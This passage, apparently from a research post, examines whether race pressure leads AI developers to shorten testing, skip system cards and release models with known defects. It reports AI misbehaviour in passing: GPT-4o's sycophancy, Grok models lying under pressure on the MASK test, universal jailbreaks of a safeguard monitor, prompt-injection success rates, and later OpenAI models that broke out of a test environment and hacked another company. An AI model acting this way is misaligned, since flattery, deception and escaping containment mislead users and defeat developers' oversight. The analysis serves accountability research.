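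Competition also makes the necessary evidence harder to obtain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. If every company did the same, none could easily prove to the others that it was being careful, and the matching commitment would rarely apply even if all of them were careful. Outside evaluators could partly solve this problem. METR saw the confidential evidence and could publish its main conclusions about risk, though competitors would have to trust its judgement.

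### Written rules and the six-week delay

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, by at least six weeks for its next model. Amodei said the main purpose was to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. He added that no security incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models' abilities.

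A six-week delay is half the lead if the nearest competitor is three months behind. Amodei presented the delay as voluntary, and it goes further than Appendix A seems to require and further than some readers expected from Anthropic's prospectus. A month earlier, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had concluded from the prospectus that, apart from giving outside evaluators access, Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. He also noted Anthropic's claim that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to automate its research.

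Anthropic's written rules are good evidence of what its leaders intend, or at least of what they want to be free to do. The rules explicitly release Anthropic from an obligation to delay if it is in a close race with a careless competitor. A correlation among nine companies could not establish this. But the rules have been a poor guide to Anthropic's conduct. It abandoned an unconditional promise to pause before competitors had tested it, then delayed a model when its weaker rules apparently didn't require a delay. It could also change the rules again. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the Board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

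The delay is also hard to interpret because outsiders don't know Anthropic's original schedule. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had already finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another believed that OpenAI had slowed by a similar amount because of safety problems, and that Chinese companies were falling behind as American developers made their models harder to copy. If the second commenter is right, Anthropic lost little of its lead by delaying, which fits Armstrong's prediction that a leader takes more precautions when its margin grows. If Anthropic's rivals were as close as Amodei suggests and kept going, the delay is better evidence that a leader will sometimes give up part of a narrow lead for safety.

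## OpenAI and Google when rivals caught up

Since 2022, OpenAI and Google have each been both ahead of and behind their rivals. Comparing each company with itself at different times keeps its culture roughly constant. The table lists seven episodes in which one of the two had recently gained or lost ground, or had a rival close by. A dash means there is no firm information.

| Episode | Race position | Testing before release | System card | Known or untested defects | Evidence of a competitive motive |
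|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's response to ChatGPT, from November 2022 | Fell behind in chatbots | – | – | – | Internal emergency, but no link to a defect |
| OpenAI after DeepSeek R1, early 2025 | Lead narrowed | Days, down from months | Weeks late for one product | Possible gaps in tests for dangerous abilities | Press reports based on staff and testers |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Claimed the lead | Some, length unknown | Missing for about two weeks or more | – | Timing only |
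| OpenAI's GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Ahead in users | Standard tests and a small user trial | None, as a minor update | Flattery | Usage figures, but no mention of rivals |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Fell behind Google | Several weeks with chosen customers | – | None identified | Internal memo, but OpenAI denies that it set the date |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Trying to regain the lead in coding | Over 3,500 hours of attacks on one safeguard | On time | Ways around that safeguard, and no reliable test of autonomy | Timing only |
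| Google's Deep Think upgrade, February 2026 | Near the front | Some, length unknown | A week late | No published tests of dangerous abilities | Timing only |

Google's response to ChatGPT is the least informative of these cases. After OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Google declared a "code red", an order to concentrate on one urgent problem. Fortune (2025) recalled this when OpenAI declared its own code red three years later. Google evidently felt threatened, but its code red doesn't show that it tolerated more defects than before.

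### Testing time at OpenAI

The main evidence that OpenAI cut its testing is a Financial Times report of 11 April 2025, *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*. Eight people, some on OpenAI's staff and some outside testers, said they had "just days" for evaluations that used to take several months, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testing took six months for GPT-4 in 2023 and sometimes less than a week for newer models. One tester called the change reckless, saying the company should have been growing more cautious.

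The timing fits Armstrong and colleagues' prediction that a leader takes fewer precautions when its lead shrinks. OpenAI tested GPT-4 when it was far ahead. By April 2025 it had several close competitors, including DeepSeek, whose open-weight model R1 had nearly matched OpenAI's best reasoning models in January. TechBriefly links the shorter tests to DeepSeek, while City AM names Google, Meta and xAI. These accounts are better evidence of a motive than the timing alone, but most of their sources are anonymous.

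Developers also release models more often now. Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* that OpenAI released GPT-5.2 less than a month after GPT-5.1. A company that releases one model a month and tests each for a week does about six weeks of testing in half a year. That is roughly a quarter of the time OpenAI spent testing GPT-4, although the week spent on any single model is only a twenty-sixth. Small updates may also need less testing, but the faster schedule could itself be a response to rivals.

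Two complaints concern the quality of the tests. Fine-tuning a model, or training it further on specialised material, can reveal hidden abilities when the model is tested again. According to The Decoder, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o could solve a particular biological task after fine-tuning, but published no such results for newer models. If it chose not to run the test on them, it released them without testing for a dangerous capability. Evaluators also tested unfinished versions of models, known as checkpoints, and a former technical employee called this bad practice.

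OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were almost identical to the final models and that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. With its o3 model that same month, OpenAI also introduced a test of whether a model can carry out a complete attack on a simulated computer network, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute still listed strong external testing among OpenAI's achievements.

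Other developers have also shortened testing. In Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said that independent evaluators used to get about five weeks with an unreleased model and now sometimes get five days. If developers in general have cut testing, the cause is more likely to be something they share, such as the number of rivals or the pace of releases, than any one company's position.

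### Late system cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a system card and said the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". On 2 April it said it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but it still hadn't published one a week later, as Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. Google had submitted earlier Gemini models to British government evaluators, but it didn't answer when Nolan and Kahn asked whether it had submitted this one to British or American evaluators.

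In 2023 Google had promised the White House that it would publish a report on every major model more powerful than the existing state of the art. The promise covers only models that take the lead, so a company could have released the same model without a report if a rival already had one as powerful. OpenAI had broken a similar promise earlier in 2025, when it released Deep Research, a tool that researches questions online, weeks before publishing its system card.

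Outside experts blamed competition. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that the pressure to be first had grown and that safety standards were falling across the industry. But DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day the Trump administration took office and revoked its predecessor's executive order on AI. American developers then had both a new rival and less reason to fear regulators, and either could explain the missing cards.

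Google's upgrade of Deep Think on 12 February 2026 led to a similar dispute. Deep Think is a mode of the Gemini models that spends extra computing power on each question. The upgrade scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. In its safety framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance", but it published none with this one. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes how the Midas Project, a watchdog group, asked why. Google first replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied, then added that it had done further tests and found the upgrade safe.

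A week after the upgrade, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro and said the model's improved core had first appeared in Deep Think, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Subscribers had therefore apparently spent that week using a new model whose safety results were not public. Mowshowitz recounts in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google corrected its first statement but maintained that its framework hadn't required new tests.

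Noam Brown, a researcher at rival OpenAI, offered one defence. He argued that Deep Think's release changed little because anyone willing to pay for enough computing power could already get more out of existing models than Deep Think offered. He thought developers should test every model with a large computing budget from the start. But he wrote this when people believed that the upgrade ran on the older model, and his argument is weaker for a new model.

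Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) suggests that the hazard was small. Google evaluated the model mainly in Deep Think mode and found that it reached none of the framework's critical capability levels. Deep Think did considerably worse on cyberattacks than the ordinary mode once Google accounted for its higher cost. The card gives no dates for the tests, so Google may have finished them before or after the upgrade came out. Google has since clarified in its framework when it reassesses new versions, according to Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

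In all three cases the company was at or near the front. This fits the theory that developers tolerate defects when the race is close better than the theory that they do so when they fall behind. But followers also release models without system cards, as xAI did with Grok 4, and journalists probably look harder at a model that its maker calls the best in the world.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

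The update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. For the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that users in the trial preferred the updated version and were more likely to return to it daily.

Accounts differ over what OpenAI's testers had noticed. OpenAI acknowledges that some of them felt the model was slightly off, but says its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI released the model knowing about the defect. OpenAI says it had discussed the risk for some time but had no test for it in the release process. Anthropic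 had built a test for sycophancy in 2022. Releasing a model with a known defect and not testing for a known risk both count as tolerance.

OpenAI says it released the update because users in the trial liked it. Neither account attributes the decision to a particular rival, and a monopolist would also want people to use its product every day. How dangerous OpenAI thought the defect was explains the decision at least as well as competition does. At the time, the safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, and OpenAI treated personality problems as less serious. It has since promised to let such problems block a release.

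OpenAI monitored complaints about the update over the weekend, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April, and on Monday began a full return to the previous version, which took about a day. But the previous version, from late March, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said this of "the last couple of" updates. OpenAI kept the March version because it was better at mathematics, science and coding, and replaced it as the default only in August, with GPT-5. Within days, OpenAI had removed the flattery that users mocked, but it left a milder form in place for more than three months. This fits the idea that competition for customers leads to quick repairs only when customers object.

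The milder form may also have caused harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died, but did not tie each case to one version.

The clearest evidence about competition dates from after OpenAI had made ChatGPT safer. In October 2025 Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". He said that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo included a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. Turley explicitly connected competition with the commercial cost of a safety improvement. This doesn't show that OpenAI undid the improvement, and in December the company reported that GPT-5.2 did better than earlier models in tests on self-harm and emotional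 reliance.

### The code red over Gemini 3

Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025 and moved ahead of OpenAI. On 1 December Altman declared a code red, which put more resources into ChatGPT and postponed other projects, including advertising. GPT-5.2 came out ten days later. *When Speed Beats Perfection* (Garner, 2025), a second-hand account in a newsletter, says that some employees wanted more time and managers overruled them.

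Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, said the code red had helped with the release but wasn't the reason for its date. OpenAI said business customers had been trying the model for several weeks, so, as Kahn points out, it must have existed before the code red. This answers the charge that OpenAI built the model in a panic. OpenAI could still have brought the release forward, because those customers were testing how well the model worked, and safety tests can take longer.

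Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the company had declared several code reds before, so this one was also less exceptional than it sounded. The memo is direct evidence that a rival's progress changed OpenAI's priorities. But none of these accounts identifies a defect that OpenAI would have repaired with more time, so the episode is better evidence that OpenAI hurried than that it tolerated defects.

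### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026. The release was part of an effort to regain the lead in AI coding, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). GPT-5.3-Codex was also the first model that OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI wasn't sure the model was that capable but couldn't rule it out, so it applied safeguards against criminal users.

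The dispute concerned a different set of safeguards, which protect against the model itself deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI's framework required these safeguards for any model rated High and that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them. A California law in force since January requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so the omission could be illegal. OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that also have long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said its tests had not found that ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

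OpenAI's system card makes the second half of that defence look weak. In it, OpenAI concedes that it has no robust test of long-range autonomy and relies on substitutes, and reports that US government testers saw the model still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. In July 2026 two later OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked another company over several days, and the Midas Project's founder argued that these models clearly had long-range autonomy, as Nolan reported that month. Those models were more capable, however, so the incident doesn't show what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February.

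A developer that admits its model has a dangerous ability has to pay for safeguards or wait, which gives it a reason to interpret its own rules leniently. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, described "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities. Karnofsky didn't think that Anthropic had given in to it. The only evidence of such pressure at OpenAI is that the dispute arose over a release meant to win back a market.

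The card also contains an unusually clear example of OpenAI tolerating known defects. OpenAI had testers attack the monitor meant to block dangerous requests. In 1,375 hours they found six universal jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a safeguard on every request in a test set, and 14 prompts that worked on most of the requests. Given its other safeguards, OpenAI decided not to hold back the release over these jailbreaks and promised to fix them later. The UK AI Security Institute found another universal jailbreak in about ten hours.

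OpenAI thus released a product that it knew had a hazardous defect, and planned to fix the defect after it began selling. Competition may have had little influence on this decision, since no developer knows how to make a safeguard that nobody can get around. A company without competitors might have waited for these repairs, or it might have released the product anyway because it expected testers to soon find more defects.

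### Lapses from a lead and delays under pressure

If race pressure causes these lapses, companies with comfortable leads should have fewer of them. GPT-4o is a partial counterexample, because ChatGPT was far more popular than any other chatbot but OpenAI's lead in capability was small. Google claimed a lead when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a system card, but that lead was hardly comfortable. OpenAI had a long lead in capability with GPT-4, which is almost the only such case, and it tested the model for six months.

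OpenAI's handling of emotional attachment to chatbots can be compared over a longer period. In 2020 some OpenAI researchers worried about Replika, an app built on the company's technology whose users often fell in love with their AI companions. OpenAI and Replika parted ways, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its models for adult content. In October 2025, the month of the Code Orange, Altman said that adults would soon be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. By then OpenAI knew more about the risks of attachment, because a month-long study of 981 people had found that the heaviest users tended to have the worst mental and social outcomes. It had also added protections, such as detecting distress, and was planning age checks.

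Competition had grown enormously over those five years, but OpenAI had also changed in other ways. It had hired thousands of people, many from technology companies that depend on keeping users' attention, and in 2023 it began tracking how often people used ChatGPT, which was controversial among its staff. A comparison over this period therefore doesn't hold the company's culture constant.

Google's two versions of Deep Think came three months apart. Google announced the first in November 2025 and gave it to safety testers before subscribers, according to Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*. It was still testing that version after Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5, which slightly beat Gemini 3 Pro on a coding benchmark, according to Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. Google therefore accepted a delay with a rival close behind, as OpenAI later did with GPT-6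 Astra. In February, after both OpenAI and Anthropic had released stronger models, Google released the second version without publishing any safety results. Google's culture can't have changed much in those three months. The change in its lead could explain the difference, but a simpler explanation is that Google regarded the first version as a new product and the second as an update.

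## xAI and Meta as followers that moved in opposite directions

In December 2025, xAI and Meta both had a D in the *AI Safety Index*, with xAI fourth and Meta sixth. By July 2026, Meta was fourth with a D+, and xAI was seventh with an F. Both are American companies with very large budgets, and both were behind the leaders at both dates, so being a follower cannot by itself explain why they diverged. But their distance from the leaders changed. On Epoch AI's index, Meta went from about a year and a half behind to under six months, and xAI went from about five months behind to almost eleven. The grades fit the idea that developers skimp more on safety when they fall behind, but the companies' decisions about particular defects, especially xAI's, fit it less well.

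### A limit on how often Grok may lie

In February 2025 xAI (2025) published a draft safety framework for future versions of its chatbot, Grok, and promised an update within three months. In the update, published after six months, xAI (2025) set two numerical conditions for releasing a model. The model must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and its dishonesty rate on the MASK benchmark must be below one in two.

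MASK uses 1,000 questions to test whether a model lies under pressure. For example, a tester might tell a model to write advertising for a tobacco company and then ask it whether smoking causes cancer. In a separate conversation without the pressure, the tester finds out what the model believes. The model has lied if it consistently says that smoking causes cancer in the neutral conversation but explicitly denies it as an advertiser. The dishonesty rate is the share of all questions on which the model lies. Evasive answers don't count as lies, and neither do false answers to questions on which the model has no consistent belief, so a model with few consistent beliefs can have a low dishonesty rate.

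xAI included the test because it thinks a tendency to deceive could make it harder for people to keep control of AI systems. The critique *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI pursues dangerous goals that its developers never intended. If the critique is right, the hazard is small, and a company guided by hazard could reasonably tolerate a high score. xAI's own limits point the same way, since it allowed ten times as many failures on lying as on questions related to weapons.

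### Releases over and near the limit

| Model | Date of system card | Dishonesty rate | Below xAI's limit of 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 43% | Yes |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% | No |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | September 2025 | 47% | Yes |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | September 2025 | 63% | No |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | November 2025 | 49% | Yes |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 27% (modified test) | Yes |
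| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 0.67% (new grading) | Limit dropped |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 1.90% (new grading) | Limit dropped |

xAI published the result for Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model, six days after the date of the framework. In xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), the company did not mention the limit. It wrote that the result raised no serious concerns because it didn't expect many people to use the model as a general assistant. It also suggested that its safety training might be partly responsible, since this taught the model to answer anything that didn't clearly express a prohibited aim. The model was weaker than Grok 4 on every test of dangerous abilities, which is a genuine argument from hazard. But the framework made no exception for programming models, and xAI had run MASK on this one because people could also use it as a general chatbot. Gallagher argues that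 loss of control may be a greater risk with models that act on their own, as programming agents do.

xAI had little time to apply its new rule. xAI said it had "quietly released" the model under the code name Sonic a week before announcing it, so some users had it within days of the rule's publication, and possibly before. The company was therefore publishing a limit that a nearly finished product would fail, which looks more like carelessness than a response to a particular rival.

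A month later, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reported that adding a few sentences to the model's standing instructions, telling it to answer truthfully, cut the dishonesty rate from 47 to 21 percent with reasoning and from 63 to 54 percent without. Including those sentences would have taken almost no effort, but xAI left them out of the instructions it deployed and advised developers who needed a truthful model to add their own. Its August framework had said that xAI instructs its models not to deceive users. Lack of time cannot explain the omission. A possible commercial reason is that business customers want a model that follows their instructions closely, even when they ask it to play a role.

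xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that training the model to be honest reduced lying, although the new model lied more often than Grok 4. (The 49 percent that Gallagher calls an honesty rate is the rate of dishonesty.) With 1,000 questions, the margin of error is about three percentage points, so xAI could not be confident that Grok 4.1 Thinking was below the limit. The model also gave in to a user's mistaken suggestion 19 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for Grok 4.

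According to the same card, xAI's filter for incoming requests missed 3 percent of restricted biology questions and practically none of the chemistry questions. When testers added text meant to trick the filter, it missed 20 percent of the biology questions and 12 percent of the chemistry questions. These figures don't prove that xAI breached the stricter limit, because the model may refuse what the filter lets through. They suggest that xAI controlled the more hazardous defect better, at least against people who didn't try to get around the filter.

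By April 2026 that pattern had weakened. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes new tests by outsiders and a much lower rate of lying. But the model complied with 30 percent of explicitly malicious tasks, such as fraud and cybercrime, compared with 14 percent for Grok 4.1 Thinking on the same test. Attackers who hid instructions in the material it was reading succeeded 33 percent of the time, up from 5 percent. If xAI had been fixing the most dangerous defects first, it would probably have dealt with these before reducing the model's lying.

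### How xAI dropped the limit

In December 2025, xAI (2025) rewrote its framework to comply with California's new AI law and kept the MASK rule, which gave the rule legal weight. In the version that took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) removed the rule and every other numerical limit. It now promises to release a model only if the risks are "acceptable", a term from the European Union's code of practice for AI developers.

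Grok 4.5 came out eight days later. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it was the first model from the company, which now trades as SpaceXAI, since it went public and acquired the programming start-up Cursor. Forkast criticised the launch for coming without a system card or any safety results. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), published six days after the launch, describes the model's MASK result as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". SpaceXAI had also changed the grading so that obvious role-play no longer counts as lying. The change is defensible, since an actor who reads a false line isn't deceiving anyone, but it makes the fall from 27 percent to 0.67 percent impossible to interpret.

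SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) states that the model's knowledge of dangerous biology and chemistry is below the safety thresholds in the company's framework. The published framework contains no figures that an outsider could use to check this.

### Grok's public failures

On 8 July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Adolf Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on X, the social network that xAI has owned since March 2025. xAI blamed a change to Grok's code and instructions, which it said was active for 16 hours and included a line telling Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. xAI deleted posts, temporarily stopped Grok's text replies and apologised four days later. A Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts, and the Polish government said it would report xAI to the European Commission.

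xAI launched Grok 4 the day after the posts without a safety report, as Fortune's *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4* (2025) noted. The company dated xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) 20 August, six weeks later.

The second incident lasted longer. From late December 2025, X users asked Grok to undress people in photographs, including children, and it often complied. On 9 January X restricted image generation in Grok's replies to paying subscribers, which left the defect in place for them. On 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) cites the investigation that California's attorney general opened the same day. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and the European Union opened investigations.

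xAI took hours to act on the first defect and about two weeks to address the second, which arguably did more harm. Blocking image requests may be technically harder than deleting a line of instructions. But the difference also fits the distinction between defects that customers bear and those that others bear. The antisemitic posts embarrassed xAI in front of its own users, whereas the users who requested the images wanted them and other people suffered. Common Sense Media describes a related choice. Grok's companion characters engaged in erotic role-play, used notifications to bring users back to it, and rewarded daily use. Even characters meant for teenagers drifted into explicit content. xAI had designed these features to keep people using the product, which would be profitable at any position in the race.

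### Meta after Llama 4

Meta's record contains fewer measurements. In April 2025 it released Llama 4 as an open-weight model, two months after publishing its first safety framework. In June it put Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, in charge of a new AI laboratory. Its leading model of 2026, Muse Spark, is closed, so people can use it only through Meta.

The Future of Life Institute credits Meta with explaining in more detail how it identifies risks and how attackers might misuse its models. Meta's framework also has provisions on loss of control, and the company pays outsiders for finding faults that could contribute to a catastrophe. The table compares Meta's July 2026 grades with xAI's.

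| Domain | Meta | xAI | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | D+ | D− | 0.6 |
| Current Harms | D− | F | 0.7 |
| Safety Frameworks | C− | D | 0.7 |
| Existential Safety | F | F | 0 |
| Governance and Accountability | D+ | F | 1.3 |
| Information Sharing | D+ | D | 0.3 |

Over a third of the total difference comes from governance, which is only indirectly connected to the defects in a company's models. Even on governance, the Institute criticises Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways, though it considers the company's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper.

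Meta still lacks measurable risk thresholds and a way to audit whether it follows its framework. Its rise from sixth to fourth exaggerates the improvement, since its grade rose by only one step and the grades of the two companies it overtook fell. Meta improved its documents and procedures, but without benchmark results for Meta, the grades can't show whether Muse Spark behaves better than Llama 4 did.

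The improvement came as Meta was catching up quickly. Its best score on Epoch AI's index rose by more than 21 points between December 2025 and June 2026, as much as the top score normally rises in a year and a half. In Armstrong's model with private capabilities, a stronger team takes more precautions. But the new laboratory could explain both changes, because a company that rebuilds its AI research with new managers and more money may improve both its model and its safety framework.

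### Leadership, law and customers

Elon Musk has run xAI throughout, so his leadership is a better explanation of its generally permissive approach than of its fall in the ranking. SpaceXAI advertises "non-intrusive safeguards" for Grok 4.5 and says it doesn't restrict any legitimate use. The instruction behind the July 2025 posts reflected a similar attitude. The Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and no procedure linking a breached threshold to release decisions, which would explain how the company could publish a limit and ignore it within a week. At Meta, leadership changed before the improvement, which fits a leadership explanation, but Mark Zuckerberg remained in charge of the company.

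Regulation explains the divergence poorly. Both companies are subject to the same California law, whose maximum penalty, according to Gallagher, is $1 million per violation. In July 2025 xAI agreed to sign the safety chapter of the European code of practice, while Meta refused to sign any of it, yet xAI ended up with the lower grade. Both signed the White House Accord in September 2026. The California law may still have affected what xAI wrote, because a company that can be penalised for breaking its own rules has a reason to avoid precise ones. However, xAI kept its numerical limits for the first six months the law was in force.

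Meta has a stronger reason for caution than xAI because it earns nearly all its revenue from advertisers. X also sells advertising, but many large advertisers left after Musk bought it in 2022, so xAI had less to lose from another scandal. xAI's customers changed in 2026, when it began to market Grok mainly for programming and office work. With Grok 4.5, it introduced a test of whether a programming agent claims to have done work it never did. SpaceXAI reports a score of 84 percent for Grok 4.5, where higher means more honest, compared with 65 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 59 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. A year earlier, it had argued that dishonesty mattered less in a model built for programming. This reversal fits the idea that companies fix the defects that paying customers notice.

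Meta's move away from open weights may have helped its grade slightly, since the Index gives credit for stopping users from training safeguards out of a model. A closed model is also easier to correct after release. But xAI's grade fell while it sold its main models as closed models, so closing a model isn't enough to raise a grade.

xAI's record only partly fits its position in the race. It breached the MASK limit in August 2025, when it was relatively close to the front. OpenAI's GPT-5, released that month, scores 150 on Epoch AI's index. xAI's best model in December scored about 147 and was probably Grok 4, released in July, so xAI was probably about two and a half months behind in August. It then reduced its models' lying while falling further behind, and dropped the limit when it was almost eleven months behind.

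After that, xAI caught up quickly. On Artificial Analysis's test of professional work, Grok 4.3 was 675 points behind the best model listed in SpaceXAI's July card, and Grok 4.5 was 221 behind. In August, Grok 4.6 was 96 points behind a newer leader, Claude Opus 5. If these points work like chess ratings, judges would prefer Grok 4.3's work to the leader's about 2 percent of the time, Grok 4.5's 22 percent and Grok 4.6's 37 percent. The gap is less certain in programming. In July, SpaceXAI reported that Grok 4.5 scored 29 percent on very long programming tasks, ahead of two Anthropic models at 26 and 24 percent. In August, an outside company reported almost the same score for Grok 4.5 on a revised version of the test, but 49 and 45 percent for the two Anthropic models.

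As the gap narrowed, SpaceXAI's safety record became mixed. It had outsiders test Grok 4.6's hacking abilities without safeguards. The model's compliance with forbidden requests fell from 0.73 to 0.04 percent on the company's standard set of attacks, but rose from 1.5 to 3.9 percent on another set. Neither the theory that followers skimp on safety nor the theory that close races are dangerous predicts this mixed record.

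## Releases of models able to find and exploit software flaws

In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI all built models that could find flaws in software and write *exploits*, programs that use a flaw to attack a computer. Their decisions are easier to compare because they faced roughly the same type of hazard at about the same time. The companies made different choices about access, delay and safeguards, although the US government made some of those choices for them.

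### Six releases in five months

Many of the comparable scores come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which has models attack simulated company networks. A full attack on one of these networks, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network has no active defenders, and its builders deliberately left a way in. In April, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Another common test, ExploitBench, measures how close a model gets to a complete exploit for each of 41 recent flaws in the Chrome browser.

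| Model and date | Race position | Measured capability | Access | Delay before general release | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos Preview, April | Front | The Last Ones: 3 of 10 | Selected defenders | Two months, until Fable 5 | Restricted access |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 23 April | Front | The Last Ones: 3 of 10 | General | None reported | OpenAI's strongest so far |
| Anthropic's Fable 5, 9 June | Front | At least equal to Mythos Preview without safeguards | General, but suspended from 12 June to 1 July | See Mythos Preview | Filters pass risky requests to a weaker model |
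| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 26 June | Front | Similar to Mythos Preview on ExploitBench | Selected partners at first | A few weeks planned, at the government's request | Refusals, filters and account reviews |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3, 16 July | Behind | The Last Ones: 1 of 10 | General, with open weights planned by 27 July | None reported | Did not prevent attacks in tests |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | Front | ExploitBench: 100% | General, except for advanced cyber work | Four weeks after a public warning | Stronger refusals and monitoring |

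The two American companies scored almost the same on Epoch AI's index in June, although *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic's new model ranked first on the Artificial Analysis index.

Google and xAI are harder to compare with the other developers. Gemini 3.1 Pro was below the critical levels in Google's safety framework, so Google did not yet face the same decision. The Future of Life Institute found no procedure at xAI for acting on dangerous test results.

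### Equal scores and opposite decisions in April

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to organisations that defend important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company would not give the public access until it had safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public that same month (*GPT-5.5 System Card*, 2026, dated 23 April). AISI found that it was about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A week after the release, Willison (2026) pointed out that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos Preview, was available to anyone. Both models completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*,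 but with so few attempts the difference could easily be luck.

These release decisions are the closest match in the 2026 record, and they suggest that competitive position matters. OpenAI was the second developer to reach this level of ability, and it released its model more widely than the first did. It also had a commercial reason to hurry. In April, Axios reported that OpenAI was offering a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to government offices while the White House was still negotiating for access to Mythos Preview.

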